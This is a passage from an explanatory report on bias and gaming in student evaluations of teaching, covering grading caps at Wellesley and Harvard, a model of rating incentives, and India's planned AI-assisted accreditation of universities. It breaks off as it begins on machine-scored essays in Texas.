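| Courses with mathematics | about −32 | about −28 |
| Professors only | no difference | +25.8 |

Overall, male students rated female teachers 0.2 points lower than male teachers on a five-point scale. That is enough to lower a lecturer's score from the department mean of 4.3 to 4.1, which is "below average". The bias was strongest against junior women, particularly PhD students, who often submit their ratings when they apply for their first job. Yet students with female teachers got the same grades, worked the same hours and did just as well later as students with male teachers.

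Male students also rated the course materials slightly lower, by 5.7 per cent of a standard deviation, when their teacher was a woman, even though every section of a course used the same ones. The form asked about the teacher first, so a low opinion of the teacher may have carried over to the materials.

Random assignment guarantees that male and female teachers had similar students, but the teachers may still have taught differently. Mengel and colleagues accept this, and use "gender bias" for any difference in ratings that grades and effort can't explain. They give the example of a male teacher who opens every session with a joke about football and so gets better ratings from students who like football. Equal exam results don't rule out differences in teaching, because ratings are only loosely related to exam results. A class can be less clear or less enjoyable without the students doing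 any worse in the exam. The estimates are also probably less precise than they look, because Mengel and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if the sections were independent, even though the average teacher taught about eight of them.

### Large gaps in some places, tiny ones in others

Two studies from 2026 show how much results still differ. Coccorese, Dell'Anno and Restaino (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Stereotypes*, analysed 12,994 evaluations that 2,218 students at a large Italian public university gave to 143 teachers. They compared the ratings each student gave to different teachers, which removes the effect of some students rating more harshly than others. Male teachers got higher ratings, especially from male students, but this advantage shrank as students gained experience of university. The method can't remove the effect of differences in teaching, and the sample includes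 only 143 teachers.

At Maastricht, male students showed the opposite trend, with about twice as much bias in later years as in the first year. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the trend depends on which courses students go on to take.

The other study, *Rethinking Bias in Student Evaluations at the Intersection of Gender and STEM* (2026), presented at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association, used five years of ratings from a large research university. The researchers expected women to score lower, especially in science and engineering. The differences were statistically significant but negligible in size. Size matters more here because almost any difference is significant with enough data.

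A negligible difference between men's and women's ratings may hide bias. Ayllón and colleagues examined 263,460 evaluations from the University of Girona in Spain, where women scored 0.015 standard deviations above men. After adjustment for the characteristics of teachers, courses and students, and for final grades, women scored 0.046 below. Students' choice of courses is part of the explanation. Women taught 48 per cent of the classes that female students took, but only 34 per cent of those that male students took. In a separate survey of 359 American undergraduates, those with more sexist attitudes had taken fewer courses from women, even compared with students in the same major. Women therefore teach fewer of the students who would mark them down, though this may not hold for a woman who teaches a compulsory economics course.

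Even after adjustment, the gap at Girona is only about a third of the one Mengel and colleagues calculate for a Maastricht class with equal numbers of men and women. The settings may explain some of the difference. At Maastricht, the gap was much larger in mathematics. In the French data, male students favoured male instructors significantly in every subject except sociology, the only one where nearly half the instructors were women. Aragón, Pietri and Powell (2023), in *Gender bias in teaching evaluations*, found that bias at an American university depended on the mix of men and women in the department and on the level of the course, and could hurt either sex. Higher Ed Dive reports that teachers there usually got higher ratings in upper-level courses, unless they were in their department's gender minority. However, the Maastricht gap was much the same whether most of a course's teachers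 were men or women, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

Ayllón and colleagues point out that the designs also measure different things. An experiment with swapped names tests how students rate identical behaviour, whereas random assignment tests how they rate men and women who may behave differently but get equal results. If students like a loud, confident manner and more men have one, random assignment will reveal a gap that swapped names will not. The Maastricht result and the online experiments that found nothing could therefore both be right.

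The penalty women face in student ratings seems to vary too much to summarize in one number. It seems largest for junior women who teach mathematical courses, while in some settings there is little or no penalty. Boring and colleagues conclude that no simple adjustment can remove the bias. If Maastricht added 0.2 points to every woman's score, the correction would be too small for a female PhD student teaching statistics and too large for a female professor.

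### Race, language and accent

In *Bias in Student Ratings of Instruction*, Stoesz, De Jaeger and colleagues reviewed 63 studies from 2012 to 2021 that used universities' official forms. The largest study of language background, by Fan and colleagues, covered 523,703 ratings of 3,123 teachers in Australia. Students gave lower ratings to women and to teachers from non-English-speaking backgrounds. The bias came from local students rather than international ones. If these teachers had been worse at explaining things, international students would probably have rated them lower too.

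Marques, Ortiz-Beltrán and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Institutional Analytics*, cite a 2024 study by Silaj and colleagues as evidence that teachers with non-native accents may get lower ratings without any measurable difference in what students learn. The lower ratings may not come from prejudice in the usual sense, because an unfamiliar accent takes effort to follow and a student may honestly report a more tiring class. Even then, the teacher is marked down for something that doesn't reduce learning.

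The evidence on race is thinner, partly because, as Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman note, universities employ so few teachers of colour. They cite research in which Black teachers had the lowest average ratings, but that is a raw gap, not adjusted for other differences between teachers. Chávez and Mitchell found lower ratings for teachers of colour, but their study covered only 14 teachers, six of whom were not white. Stoesz and colleagues list two American studies, with 1,066 and 2,870 teachers, that found no ethnic bias.

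In Israel, Gith examined ratings from 36,712 Jewish and Arab students, who gave higher ratings to teachers from their own group. Nearly three quarters of the students were Jewish, so if both groups favor their own equally, an Arab teacher with a typical class will lose more from this preference than a Jewish teacher will.

### Hard subjects and hard markers

Ratings can differ much more between subjects than between male and female teachers. At Girona, teachers in the lowest-rated fields, such as architecture and economics, scored about half a standard deviation below those in the highest-rated, such as medicine and philosophy, which is roughly ten times the adjusted gender gap there. Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman report subject differences elsewhere too, with the natural sciences rated lowest and the humanities highest. They also report that quantitative and compulsory courses get lower ratings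 than others.

Students differ in how generously they rate, so a teacher can get considerably lower ratings just by having harsher students. Ayllón and colleagues estimate that a student one standard deviation more generous than average gives the same teacher a rating 0.34 standard deviations higher. The researchers also used students' ratings to predict how generous they would be to female teachers. Of the women with the least generous quarter of classes, 29.4 per cent ended up in the bottom quarter of all ratings, compared with 17.3 per cent of the women with the most generous classes.

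### Students who don't answer

Only 36 per cent of the Maastricht students filled in the form, and they had better grades than the rest. Goos and Salomons found the same tendency among 28,240 students at European universities, according to Stoesz and colleagues. Students with higher grades were more likely to respond, and higher grades went with higher ratings. The average may therefore be too high, by an amount that depends on the response rate $r$:

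$$\bar S_{\text{observed}}-\bar S_{\text{all}}=(1-r)(\bar S_{\text{respond}}-\bar S_{\text{silent}})$$

Suppose that 36 per cent of a class responds and gives the teacher an average of 4.2, while the others would have given an average of 3.9. The published average is then 0.19 points too high, which is nearly as large as the gap between male students' ratings of male and female teachers at Maastricht.

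In a study of 6,754 ratings that Stoesz and colleagues summarise, Bacon and colleagues found that low response rates push high ratings up and low ratings down, which exaggerates the differences between teachers that a promotion committee looks at. Timing may also matter, since students who responded late gave lower ratings in one teacher's graduate classes. Making the questionnaire compulsory doesn't fully solve the problem. A Lebanese study of medical students found that it led to more inattentive answers and didn't make the ratings more reliable.

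Selective response hardly changed the gender gap at Maastricht, even though female students responded more often than male students and were less biased. If each sex keeps the bias shown in the table, the average gap is 15.0 per cent of a standard deviation among those who responded and would have been 15.8 per cent if every student had.

### Cookies and ten-point scales

Rain on the day of the questionnaire lowered ratings at Bocconi, and food can raise them. Hessler and colleagues offered chocolate cookies to some groups of medical students during a course session. Those groups rated both the teachers and the course material higher than the groups without cookies did. Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman cite this trial and an earlier one that used chocolate. Students who expect high grades also tend to give higher ratings, which gives teachers a stronger way to raise their scores than offering food.

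Like students' mood, the design of the form can affect ratings. Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik studied a university that switched from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women had scored clearly lower than men on the ten-point scale, but the gap disappeared on the six-point scale. Their explanation is that people associate a ten, but not a six, with perfection or brilliance, and hesitate to give a ten to a woman in a field where they picture brilliant people as men.

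Smaller changes also affect ratings. In studies that Stoesz and colleagues list, students gave lower ratings on web forms than on paper, and rated a course's value lower when the question asked them to look back instead of forward.

### Sorting the biases by cause

The table groups the biases by cause, because a bias carries over to a different judge only if its cause does. It also shows what happens to each bias over a teacher's career.

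| Cause | Likely examples | Over many terms |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's stereotypes | Lower ratings for women in mathematical courses, and for teachers from another cultural group | Persists, because it follows the teacher |
| The rater's mood | Rain, cookies | Averages out, unless the teacher controls it |
| Who responds | Too few weak students, too few late answers | Persists while response rates stay low |
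| The instrument | Ten-point scales, order and wording of questions, web or paper | Persists until the university changes the form |

There is some direct evidence that stereotypes affect ratings. In three experiments with written descriptions of a lecture, *The Persistence of Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2024) found that the lecturer's gender affected ratings through students' stereotypes. The effect depended on the situation, such as whether noisy students were disrupting the class. Describing the lecturer in ways that contradicted the stereotype didn't weaken it. Visual cues should have no effect when students can't see them, and this fits a study listed by Stoesz and colleagues in which attractive teachers got higher ratings face to face but not online.

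Some biases appear only when two causes combine. The ten-point scale would not lower women's ratings if students had no stereotypes about brilliance, and those stereotypes had no visible effect on ratings on the six-point scale. A university could therefore remove the gender gap by switching to the six-point scale, without changing students' beliefs. The reason for economics' low ratings is less clear. Students may dislike compulsory mathematics, harsh raters may choose economics, or the teaching may be worse, and each explanation would call for a different correction.

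## How did teachers and universities respond when ratings carried consequences?

When ratings count towards promotion, generous marking is a tempting way to improve them, because most students have a fair idea of their grade by the time they fill in the form. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), who studied ratings at the University of Washington, call it the simplest strategy, since the lecturer only has to recalibrate the grade scale. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it works.

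### Good teaching or generous marking?

Classes with higher grades do tend to give higher ratings. Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, cite a survey of the literature in which the average correlation was about .31. But good teaching could produce that correlation by itself, if students of good teachers learn more, earn better grades and rate their teachers highly. Let the average grade in a class be

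$$G = cQ + X$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the teaching, $c$ is its effect on students' grades, and $X$ is the teacher's leniency. The rating is $S=aQ+bX+\varepsilon$, as before. If $Q$ varies between teachers, $G$ and $S$ can rise together even when $b$ is zero and leniency buys nothing. To estimate $b$, researchers need leniency to vary while the quality of teaching stays the same.

Simple correlations across classes can't separate the two explanations, however many classes they cover. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, cites correlations of .45 and .23 between how lenient students find a teacher's marking and how highly they rate the teacher. But students who like a teacher may judge the marking more kindly. On the website RateMyProfessors, ratings of easiness and quality correlate at about .6. Stroebe notes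 that the site defines easiness partly as getting an A without much work, which makes it less likely that students just mean the teacher explains hard things well.

Comparing students in the same class is better than comparing different classes, because the students all had the same teacher. Those who expect higher grades still give higher ratings. They may have learned more from the same lectures, though, so Greenwald and Gillmore also asked about things that had little to do with learning, such as the instructor's handwriting and audibility and the quality of the classroom. Students who expected better grades rated even these more highly. That is good evidence of bias in individual answers, but a lecturer can't use it to predict how much the class average would rise if everyone got a better grade.

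*Grades and student evaluations of teachers* (Krautmann and Sander, 1999) found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings, even after adjusting for learning. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) measured learning by grades in later courses. It found that ratings rose with current grades but were unrelated to learning after controlling for those grades.

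Adjusting for learning works only as well as learning is measured. An analysis of more than 50,000 college courses found that expected grades generally had no effect on ratings after adjustment for learning, but it relied on students' own reports of how much they had learned. A student who is pleased to be getting an A may well report having learned a lot. If so, adjusting for that report removes part of the effect of grades on ratings.

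The cleanest way to test whether lenient grading raises ratings is to change the grades on purpose. In a 1983 experiment by Chacko that Kotchen and Love describe, one professor taught two sections of a course and graded one on a more lenient scale. That section rated the professor 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. With only two sections, however, the gap could exist because one group of students was more cheerful. Few universities would let researchers repeat this on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from colleges that changed their grading rules.

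### The grading cap at Wellesley

In autumn 2004, Wellesley College, a small women's college near Boston, capped the average grade at 3.33, a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Average grades in the sciences and economics were already below the cap, so only the other departments, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, had to lower their grades.

Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments before and after the change:

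$$\text{effect}=(\bar S_{\text{capped, after}}-\bar S_{\text{capped, before}})-(\bar S_{\text{other, after}}-\bar S_{\text{other, before}})$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected ratings across the whole college. It can also separate the two explanations, because the college lowered grades for a reason unrelated to how well anyone taught that term.

Grades in Wellesley's capped departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the other departments. Ratings, which had averaged 3.41 on a four-point scale, fell by 0.11. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor dropped by 5 percentage points from about 61 per cent, and the share who did not recommend the professor rose from about 5 per cent to slightly over 7. Nearly every student filled in the form, because Wellesley released grades sooner to those who did, so differences in who responded can't explain the drop.

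Dividing 0.11 by 0.17 gives about 0.65 rating points per grade point. If the cap affected ratings only through grades, a lecturer who raised the class average from B+ to A− would gain about 0.2 points on the four-point scale, a useful gain for someone slightly below the department mean.

The cap may also have affected ratings in other ways. Students may have resented the policy and rated their professors lower for it, or professors may have set harder work to spread out the grades. Enrolment in the capped courses also fell by about 19 per cent, so the ratings came from a somewhat different group of students. Butcher and colleagues found no change in the test scores of students in these courses, but test scores don't measure how much students mind getting a B. If the students who minded most took other courses, the true effect is larger than the estimate. It may also be larger for a lecturer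 who marks more strictly than colleagues, because students can compare their grades across courses.

In *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations*, Gorry (2017) studied another policy change, ceilings on average grades in business courses at a large state university. A ceiling of 2.8 significantly lowered course evaluations and led more students to withdraw. According to Stroebe, a looser ceiling of 3.2 had a much smaller effect on evaluations, as one would expect if lower grades were causing the lower ratings. Together with the evidence from Wellesley, this makes a good case that lenient grading raises ratings, though good teaching probably also explains some of the usual correlation between grades and ratings.

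Shennan (2019) announced in *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy* that Wellesley would end its cap that autumn and instead require departments to discuss their grading practices every year. The cap had reduced the number of majors in the affected departments by about 30 per cent relative to the others. Students and recent graduates also worried that lower grades would put them at a disadvantage against people from other colleges.

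### Did teachers lower their standards?

Stroebe argues that teachers mark generously in order to raise their ratings, which would not follow simply from generous marking having that effect. On this account, many students want good grades for little work and give higher ratings to teachers who provide them, so teachers whose careers depend on ratings gradually make their courses easier.

In a small survey at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, published in 1980, 22 per cent of teachers said that the introduction of student ratings had led them to cover less material, and 38 per cent said they had made their courses less difficult. In another small survey, at California State University, Fullerton, 72 per cent believed that ratings encouraged staff to water down their courses. Teachers who dislike ratings may have been more likely to answer these surveys, but teachers' admissions that they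 lowered their own standards still carry some weight.

Untenured teachers have the most to lose from bad ratings. At one medium-sized state university that Stroebe cites, they gave grades half a point higher than tenured teachers did, and a study in Taiwan found something similar. This fits the theory that teachers grade leniently to get better ratings, but tenured and untenured teachers may also differ in age, experience and the courses they teach.

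The history of American grades fits less well. Grades climbed steeply in the 1960s, levelled off in the 1970s, and began to rise again in the 1980s by 0.10 to 0.15 points a decade. Colleges were adopting student ratings during that later rise, but most weren't yet using them in 1973, after the steepest increase. Many people attribute the rise in the 1960s to the Vietnam War, when bad grades could expose a student to the draft. Stuart Rojstaczer, who compiled the figures, attributes the later rise partly to compulsory student ratings, but also to rising tuition and students' growing concern with careers.

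The sciences don't fit a simple version of Stroebe's theory. Science teachers get some of the lowest ratings, so they have plenty to gain from leniency, yet they have inflated grades least. Stroebe suggests that scientists agree more closely on what a course must cover, which leaves them less freedom to make it easy. Butcher and colleagues mention that it may be easier to show a student why an answer in mathematics is wrong than why an argument in an essay lacks support. If so, mathematicians who mark strictly would have fewer arguments with students than historians who do the same.

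Universities have also tried to make lenient grading visible. Cornell published the median grade of every course, hoping that students would choose courses with lower medians. Instead, according to Stroebe, the share of students taking courses with a median of A rose by 42 per cent. Most of the increase came from students of average or lower ability. Students with the best admission test scores were less attracted to these courses.

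### Harvard since 2008

Harvard's recent history shows how much teachers' beliefs about ratings can matter. Until 2008, students ran a fairly informal system of course evaluations, and teachers could opt out. That year the faculty voted to make participation compulsory and put the university administration in charge. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that A's made up 24 per cent of grades in 2005, 40.3 per cent in 2015 and 60.2 per cent in 2025. About half of the teachers the dean's office surveyed said they could not give the grades students had earned. Teachers without tenure feared that low ratings would damage their careers.

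Yet Harvard's analysis, which Claybaugh cites, found that grades predicted evaluation scores only slightly and that workload didn't predict them at all. Teachers may therefore have been lowering their standards for very little benefit. But we would also expect a weak correlation once most students get A's, because grades hardly differ between courses any more. If every teacher marks leniently, none gains an advantage, but any teacher who stopped might still get lower ratings. Researchers can rule this out by studying a sudden change in grading, but not by comparing courses at one moment.

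Teachers faced other pressures besides student ratings. Claybaugh describes teachers competing for enrolments and a college that kept reminding them how much stress students were under. Many had also replaced exams with frequent small assignments, which tend to reward effort. Grades jumped during the year of remote teaching. The 2008 change may still have contributed to the rise in grades, but the rise can't be attributed to it alone.

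Grades fell after Claybaugh's report. Fox News reports that the share of A's was down to 53.4 per cent in autumn 2025. In an email the following January, Claybaugh acknowledged that some teachers' evaluation scores had dropped. Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, quotes Claybaugh's assurance that reviewers consider these scores alongside a course's difficulty and median grade. The drop in scores fits the Wellesley result, but the evidence is only anecdotal so far, and teachers whose scores had fallen had more reason to tell the dean than those whose scores had stayed the same.

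Students seem to have minded extra work less. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analysed about 130,000 evaluations from the three academic years up to spring 2026. In courses that ran in both autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, students reported spending about 20 per cent more time on work outside class. Most of the increase came in autumn 2024, a year before the fall in grades. The share of written comments with a negative tone stayed at about one in ten.

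The tone of comments is a rough substitute for ratings, but together with Harvard's finding that workload didn't predict scores, it suggests that students there will accept harder work as long as they still expect a good grade. In Stroebe's theory, teachers trade both easy work and easy grades for good ratings, but assigning more reading may put a teacher's ratings at less risk than giving more B's.

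In May 2026 Harvard's faculty went further and voted 458 to 201 to limit the A's in each course to 20 per cent of its undergraduates, plus four. According to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, a lecture course with 150 students can award 34 A's and a seminar of ten can award six. A-minuses remain unlimited. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, though Claybaugh has urged teachers to follow it a year early.

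A course can avoid the cap by marking work as satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead of giving letter grades. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that this is being considered for some performance courses. If many courses switch, some of the old leniency will move into courses without letter grades. Researchers may still be able to use the policy for a study like the one at Wellesley, because courses that already award few A's could serve as the comparison group.

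### Kingston and the National Student Survey

When a rating covers a whole degree course, students have their own reasons to want a high score, so staff don't need to offer anything in return for good answers. Students who answer the National Student Survey will soon be showing their degree to employers. In 2008 the BBC published a recording of staff in the psychology department at Kingston University, in London, warning students that employers would think little of a degree from a department at the bottom of the tables. One staff member encouraged students who thought something deserved a four out of five to give it a five, because students elsewhere were doing the same. The funding council that then oversaw the survey removed the department from that year's results.

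Under official guidance, universities should now promote the survey neutrally, without steering students towards particular answers or suggesting that good scores will raise the value of their degrees. The regulator investigates complaints of "inappropriate influence" and can withhold the results of the department concerned. These rules cover what staff say about the survey, but they can't stop a department from marking generously in the months before it, or students from working out for themselves that a high score benefits them.

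One recording can't show how common the practice was. The number of proven cases would also be a poor guide, because staff who coach students usually do so in a room where nobody has a reason to complain. The incentive has grown since 2008. The government has made the survey part of the Teaching Excellence Framework, a decision Stroebe (2016) objected to in *Student evaluations of teaching*, arguing that the survey probably measures enjoyment rather than learning. Caps on student numbers are now possible too, so departments have far more at stake.

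### How much of a higher score is real?

Lenient marking and coaching are both ways to game ratings, but rewarding high scores also gives people a reason to teach better. A small model helps to work out how gaming and better teaching combine.

Suppose that a lecturer puts effort $q$ into quality and effort $w$ into presentation, which here means anything that raises the score without raising quality. Leaving chance aside, the score is

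$$S=aq+bw$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the number of points that a unit of each kind of effort adds. The reward for each point is $\beta$. The costs of effort are $q^2/2$ and $w^2/(2k)$, so each extra hour is more tiring than the last, and a higher $k$ means that presentation is cheaper. The lecturer chooses $q$ and $w$ to maximise

$$\beta(aq+bw)-\frac{q^2}{2}-\frac{w^2}{2k}$$

More work on quality pays until the extra reward, $\beta a$, equals the extra cost, $q$. More presentation pays until $\beta b$ equals $w/k$. The best choices are therefore

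$$q=\beta a,\qquad w=\beta bk$$

Putting these into the score gives $S=\beta(a^2+b^2k)$, of which presentation supplies the share

$$\frac{b^2k}{a^2+b^2k}$$

With the invented values $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $k=1$, the share is $0.25/1.25$, or 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent comes from better teaching.

Presentation's share of the score doesn't depend on the reward $\beta$. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of effort, so presentation still supplies 20 per cent of the score. In this model, attaching consequences to ratings both improves teaching and inflates scores.

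A promotion committee can still be misled if presentation is easier for some lecturers than for others. Two lecturers might both face $\beta=1$ and put in quality effort of 1. One marks mathematics, where leniency is hard to disguise, and has $k=1$, while the other marks essays and has $k=2$. They teach equally well, but the mathematics lecturer scores 1.25 and the other scores 1.5.

Quality effort falls as the reward rises only if the two efforts compete for the same time. Suppose that $q$ and $w$ together can't exceed $T$ hours. Once the reward is high enough for the lecturer to use all of them, the best choice (as long as neither effort has reached zero) is

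$$q=\frac{T+\beta k(a-b)}{1+k}$$

A higher reward now lowers $q$ if $b$ is greater than $a$, that is, if an hour of presentation adds more to the score than an hour of real teaching. For example, with $a=0.5$, $b=1$, $k=1$ and $T=1$, quality effort rises with the reward until it reaches one third at $\beta=2/3$, then falls to zero at $\beta=2$. With the earlier values, $a$ is larger than $b$, so quality effort keeps rising even when time is short.

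### Which case fits the evidence?

Lenient marking doesn't seem to take time away from teaching. Giving a B+ paper an A takes no longer than giving it a B+, and may well save the lecturer an argument. One Harvard teacher told Claybaugh's office that awarding the grades students had earned required "burdensome material preparation and rhetorical positioning". For marking, then, the version with separate costs looks closer to the truth, and there is no reason to think teachers prepare their classes less because they mark generously.

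Drilling for the exam in lessons leaves less time for everything else. Braga and colleagues assumed this trade-off when they divided teaching into real teaching and teaching to the test. Stroebe counts six studies, including those from Bocconi and the Air Force Academy, that compare ratings with students' results in later courses. The relation was negative in five of them. If drilling raises ratings more than real teaching does, a bigger reward for ratings could make teaching worse.

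However, the Bocconi and Air Force Academy studies compare different teachers under the same reward system. The teachers who drilled their students might have done so even if their ratings had carried no consequences. To test the effect of the rewards, researchers would need to take students taught by the same teachers before and after ratings began to affect promotion, and compare how the two groups did in later courses.

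There is also a way for students to learn less without any drop in the teacher's effort. If generous marking is itself bad for learning, because students who are sure of a good grade study less, then learning is

$$L=q-dw=\beta(a-dbk)$$

where $d$ is the harm done by each unit of leniency. With the invented values, a higher reward reduces learning if $d$ is greater than 2, even though quality effort keeps rising.

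Kotchen and Love analyse this possibility in a fuller model, in which a professor divides time between teaching and research and also chooses the average grade. In their worked example, if the university puts a weight of $\alpha$ on ratings and $\rho$ on research, the professor's teaching effort $e$ and the student's study time $t$ are

$$e=\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\rho+1},\qquad t=\frac{1}{\alpha+\rho+1}$$

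When both weights are 1, the professor spends two thirds of the time on teaching and the student spends one third on studying. If the university doubles the weight on ratings, the professor's share rises to three quarters, but the student's falls to one quarter. Kotchen and Love also find an extreme case, outside this example, in which the professor's teaching effort falls as well, because inflated grades keep the ratings high enough for the professor to spend more time on research. A binding limit on grades removes that case.

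Students seem to study less when they expect higher grades. Philip Babcock estimated from data on nearly 8,000 classes that a one-point rise in the expected grade reduces study by 0.94 hours a week, according to Stroebe. But Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours a week on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, while the share of A's rose from 40 to 60 per cent. Other pressures can evidently outweigh the effect of easy grades.

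The evidence on marking therefore fits the version of the model in which presentation takes little effort and doesn't reduce the teacher's own effort, though students learn somewhat less because they relax. In the more damaging version, teachers give up good teaching to chase ratings. This is plausible for what happens in lessons, but the evidence for it comes from differences between teachers, not from changes in what they were rewarded for.

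## Where is AI used to score institutions, and how?

People have a reason to game an AI score only if something depends on it. In Texas, computers score schoolchildren's essays, and the results feed into official ratings of schools. In the United Kingdom, some universities use AI privately to prepare for a national assessment that human panels still carry out. India's plan is the most ambitious. It would give every university and college a pass/fail verdict, with software checking the evidence, but its launch has been delayed repeatedly.

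### India's plan to accredit without visits

The National Assessment and Accreditation Council (NAAC) assesses Indian universities and colleges. Under its old system, an institution submits a report on itself, NAAC checks the data, and a team of academics visits. According to NDTV, the system has nearly 90 parameters, of which 70 per cent are based on documents and 30 per cent on the visit. The highest grade is A++.

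The visit also served as a check on the documents. NAAC's chairman, Anil Sahasrabudhe, explained in a Times of India article that the score from the documents had to tally with the score from the visit, and that a gap of more than 30 per cent meant one of them was wrong. The article is reposted on a blog page, *NAAC extends accreditation validity; relief for universities* (krishjayaprakash, 2025).

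That check is only as reliable as the visitors. In February 2025 India's Central Bureau of Investigation was looking into claims that the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation, a university in Andhra Pradesh, had bribed a visiting team to get an A++. The Hindu reported that NAAC barred the university from accreditation for five years and barred all seven team members for life. NAAC then replaced college visits with online assessments, though a few reviewers still went to universities in person.

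Newspapers also linked the scandal to the removal of about 900 assessors, nearly a fifth of the total. But in *Accreditation of Higher Educational Institutes* (2025), the Ministry of Education told parliament that NAAC had removed 847 assessors after a review that began in October 2023, well before the arrests. The reasons included repeatedly declining visits, making more visits than colleagues, failing to write proper reports, and complaints from institutions. Some of those complaints may have concerned bribes, but the number of removals is a poor guide to how many assessors were corrupt.

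The plan to drop visits also predates the scandal. In November 2022, the government set up a committee under K. Radhakrishnan, a former head of India's space agency. In its report, published by the Ministry of Education, the committee recommends "technology-driven modern systems that could replace/minimise manual involvement". It also proposes replacing NAAC's eight grades with a simpler verdict, which officials call binary accreditation.

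### How a university would pass

Sahasrabudhe described the new system to reporters in July 2025. An institution submits documents and data on a fixed list of parameters and passes if its score reaches a threshold. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that all parameters carry equal weight, but NAAC may weight them differently.

| Type of institution | Parameters | Pass mark | Parameters needed |
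|---|---|---|---|
| University | 55 | 50% | 28 |
| Autonomous college (sets its own curriculum and exams) | 50 | 45% | 23 |
| Affiliated college (follows a university's curriculum) | 40 | 40% | 16 |

To check the documents, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning scans the institution's data.
2. The system generates questions about the institution's claims and sends them to about 100 people, chosen at random from a large pool of lecturers, retired vice-chancellors, industry experts, administrators and staff of charities.
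3. Their answers raise or lower the institution's credibility score, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5.
4. AI also monitors the credibility of the people who answer.

An institution that submits forged documents could lose the right to apply for up to three years.

In Sahasrabudhe's description, the institution supplies the evidence, people judge whether it is authentic, a fixed threshold turns the score into a verdict, and no AI model judges how good the teaching is. Headlines, including the Free Press Journal's, nevertheless called this an AI-driven assessment. AI could still affect the outcome by influencing which claims reviewers examine and how much weight each reviewer gets. If it learns to give less weight to reviewers who disagree with the majority, for example, the one person who knows that a college's laboratory doesn't exist may count for less than people who have never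 visited the college.

Sahasrabudhe also didn't explain how the credibility score combines with the pass mark. If NAAC simply multiplied the two, a university with the default credibility of 0.5 would need a perfect score on its parameters to reach 50 per cent. NAAC presumably intends something else, perhaps a minimum credibility that every institution must reach. With a low minimum, the reviewers would catch only blatant forgeries, but if a formula gave credibility a lot of weight, their opinions could decide most borderline cases.

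A college can't easily bribe reviewers if it doesn't know who they are, so asking 100 random people has an advantage over sending a team. However, most of those people will probably never have seen the college. A retired vice-chancellor can spot an implausible number of publications, but may have no way of knowing whether the library is open in the evenings.

A university that passes could then apply for one of five higher levels, with perhaps 80 to 100 parameters. NAAC would resume visits at Levels 3, 4 and 5, partly online and partly on site. It would therefore visit the strongest institutions, while those that might fall below the minimum standard would pass or fail on documents alone. This is a strange arrangement if the main aim is to protect students from very bad colleges, though it makes sense if the aim is to get thousands of small colleges into the system cheaply.

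### Nearly three years of "soon"

NAAC first promised the pass/fail system in January 2024. *Binary, multi-level accreditation for institutions in NAAC reforms; implementation in two stages* (Kaushik, 2024) reported that it would arrive within four months, and the higher levels by December. That August, NAAC (2024) asked institutions that wanted to switch to keep waiting until it published the details. *NAAC to roll out binary accreditation system from April-May 2025* (Bisht, 2025) gave the next date as spring 2025. Sahasrabudhe then gave a date of August 2025, along with the description above.

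The system had still not launched by the end of August. On 2 September, NAAC referred to it as "proposed" in its public notice *Basic (Binary) Accreditation Framework (BAF) & Maturity Based Graded Levels (MBGL) Accreditation* (2025). The notice warned universities about self-described experts who were already advising them on the new rules.

Sahasrabudhe told Tiwari (2025), in *NAAC grades to be replaced by binary system, One Nation One Data*, that AI tools to flag suspicious data were still in development. The tools are part of a planned national portal where institutions would enter their data once a year for all official agencies, instead of sending slightly different figures to each. Sahasrabudhe didn't expect to verify every institution's entries. Universities would publish the data on their own websites, and officials would step in if somebody complained. "We operate on trust," Sahasrabudhe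 said, with strict penalties for deliberate falsehoods.

In November 2025 the Times of India reported that the education ministry had told public universities to complete their accreditation under the old system until further notice. On 5 December NAAC (2025) announced that the pass/fail system was "to be launched soon". It also extended old accreditations that had expired since 27 January 2024. They stay valid until three months after the launch of the higher levels, which are due to follow the pass/fail system. A university whose grade should have lapsed in early 2024 may therefore still be advertising it.

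Two statements from that month suggest more progress. Three days after the notice, the Ministry of Education told parliament that NAAC "is implementing" the reform in two phases (*New Framework of National Assessment and Accreditation Council*, 2025). On 26 December, Parthiban (2025) wrote that NAAC had "recently launched" the new framework. But the same article reports grades for 53 institutions from October to December, all on the old letter scale. NAAC's own notice is better evidence of what NAAC had launched.

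There is little sign that the new NAAC framework launched in 2026. On 17 October an auditor visiting a government college in Nagaland called it "forthcoming" (Nagaland Post, *Pfutsero Govt College undergoes AAA audit*, 2026). On 6 November Palamuru University in Telangana held a meeting about its NAAC reports, which Suryaa News (2026) covered under a Telugu headline about working together to raise the university's grade, although the reform would abolish grades.

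On this evidence, the Indian scheme had still only been announced in late 2026. But a local auditor and a headline don't establish what NAAC has done nationally, and parts of the system may be running without publicity. ANI's *UGC Unveils Unified Portal for 2(f), 12B Status to Boost Transparency* (2026) reports that a broader bill was before a parliamentary committee in August. It would run all regulation of higher education through online systems, based on what institutions disclose about themselves.

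### Machine-scored essays in Texas schools

Texas already has a working system, although it covers schools rather than universities. The state rates public schools from A to F, and pupils' results in annual state tests largely determine the ratings of primary and middle schools. If a school keeps failing, the state can close it or replace the district's elected board.

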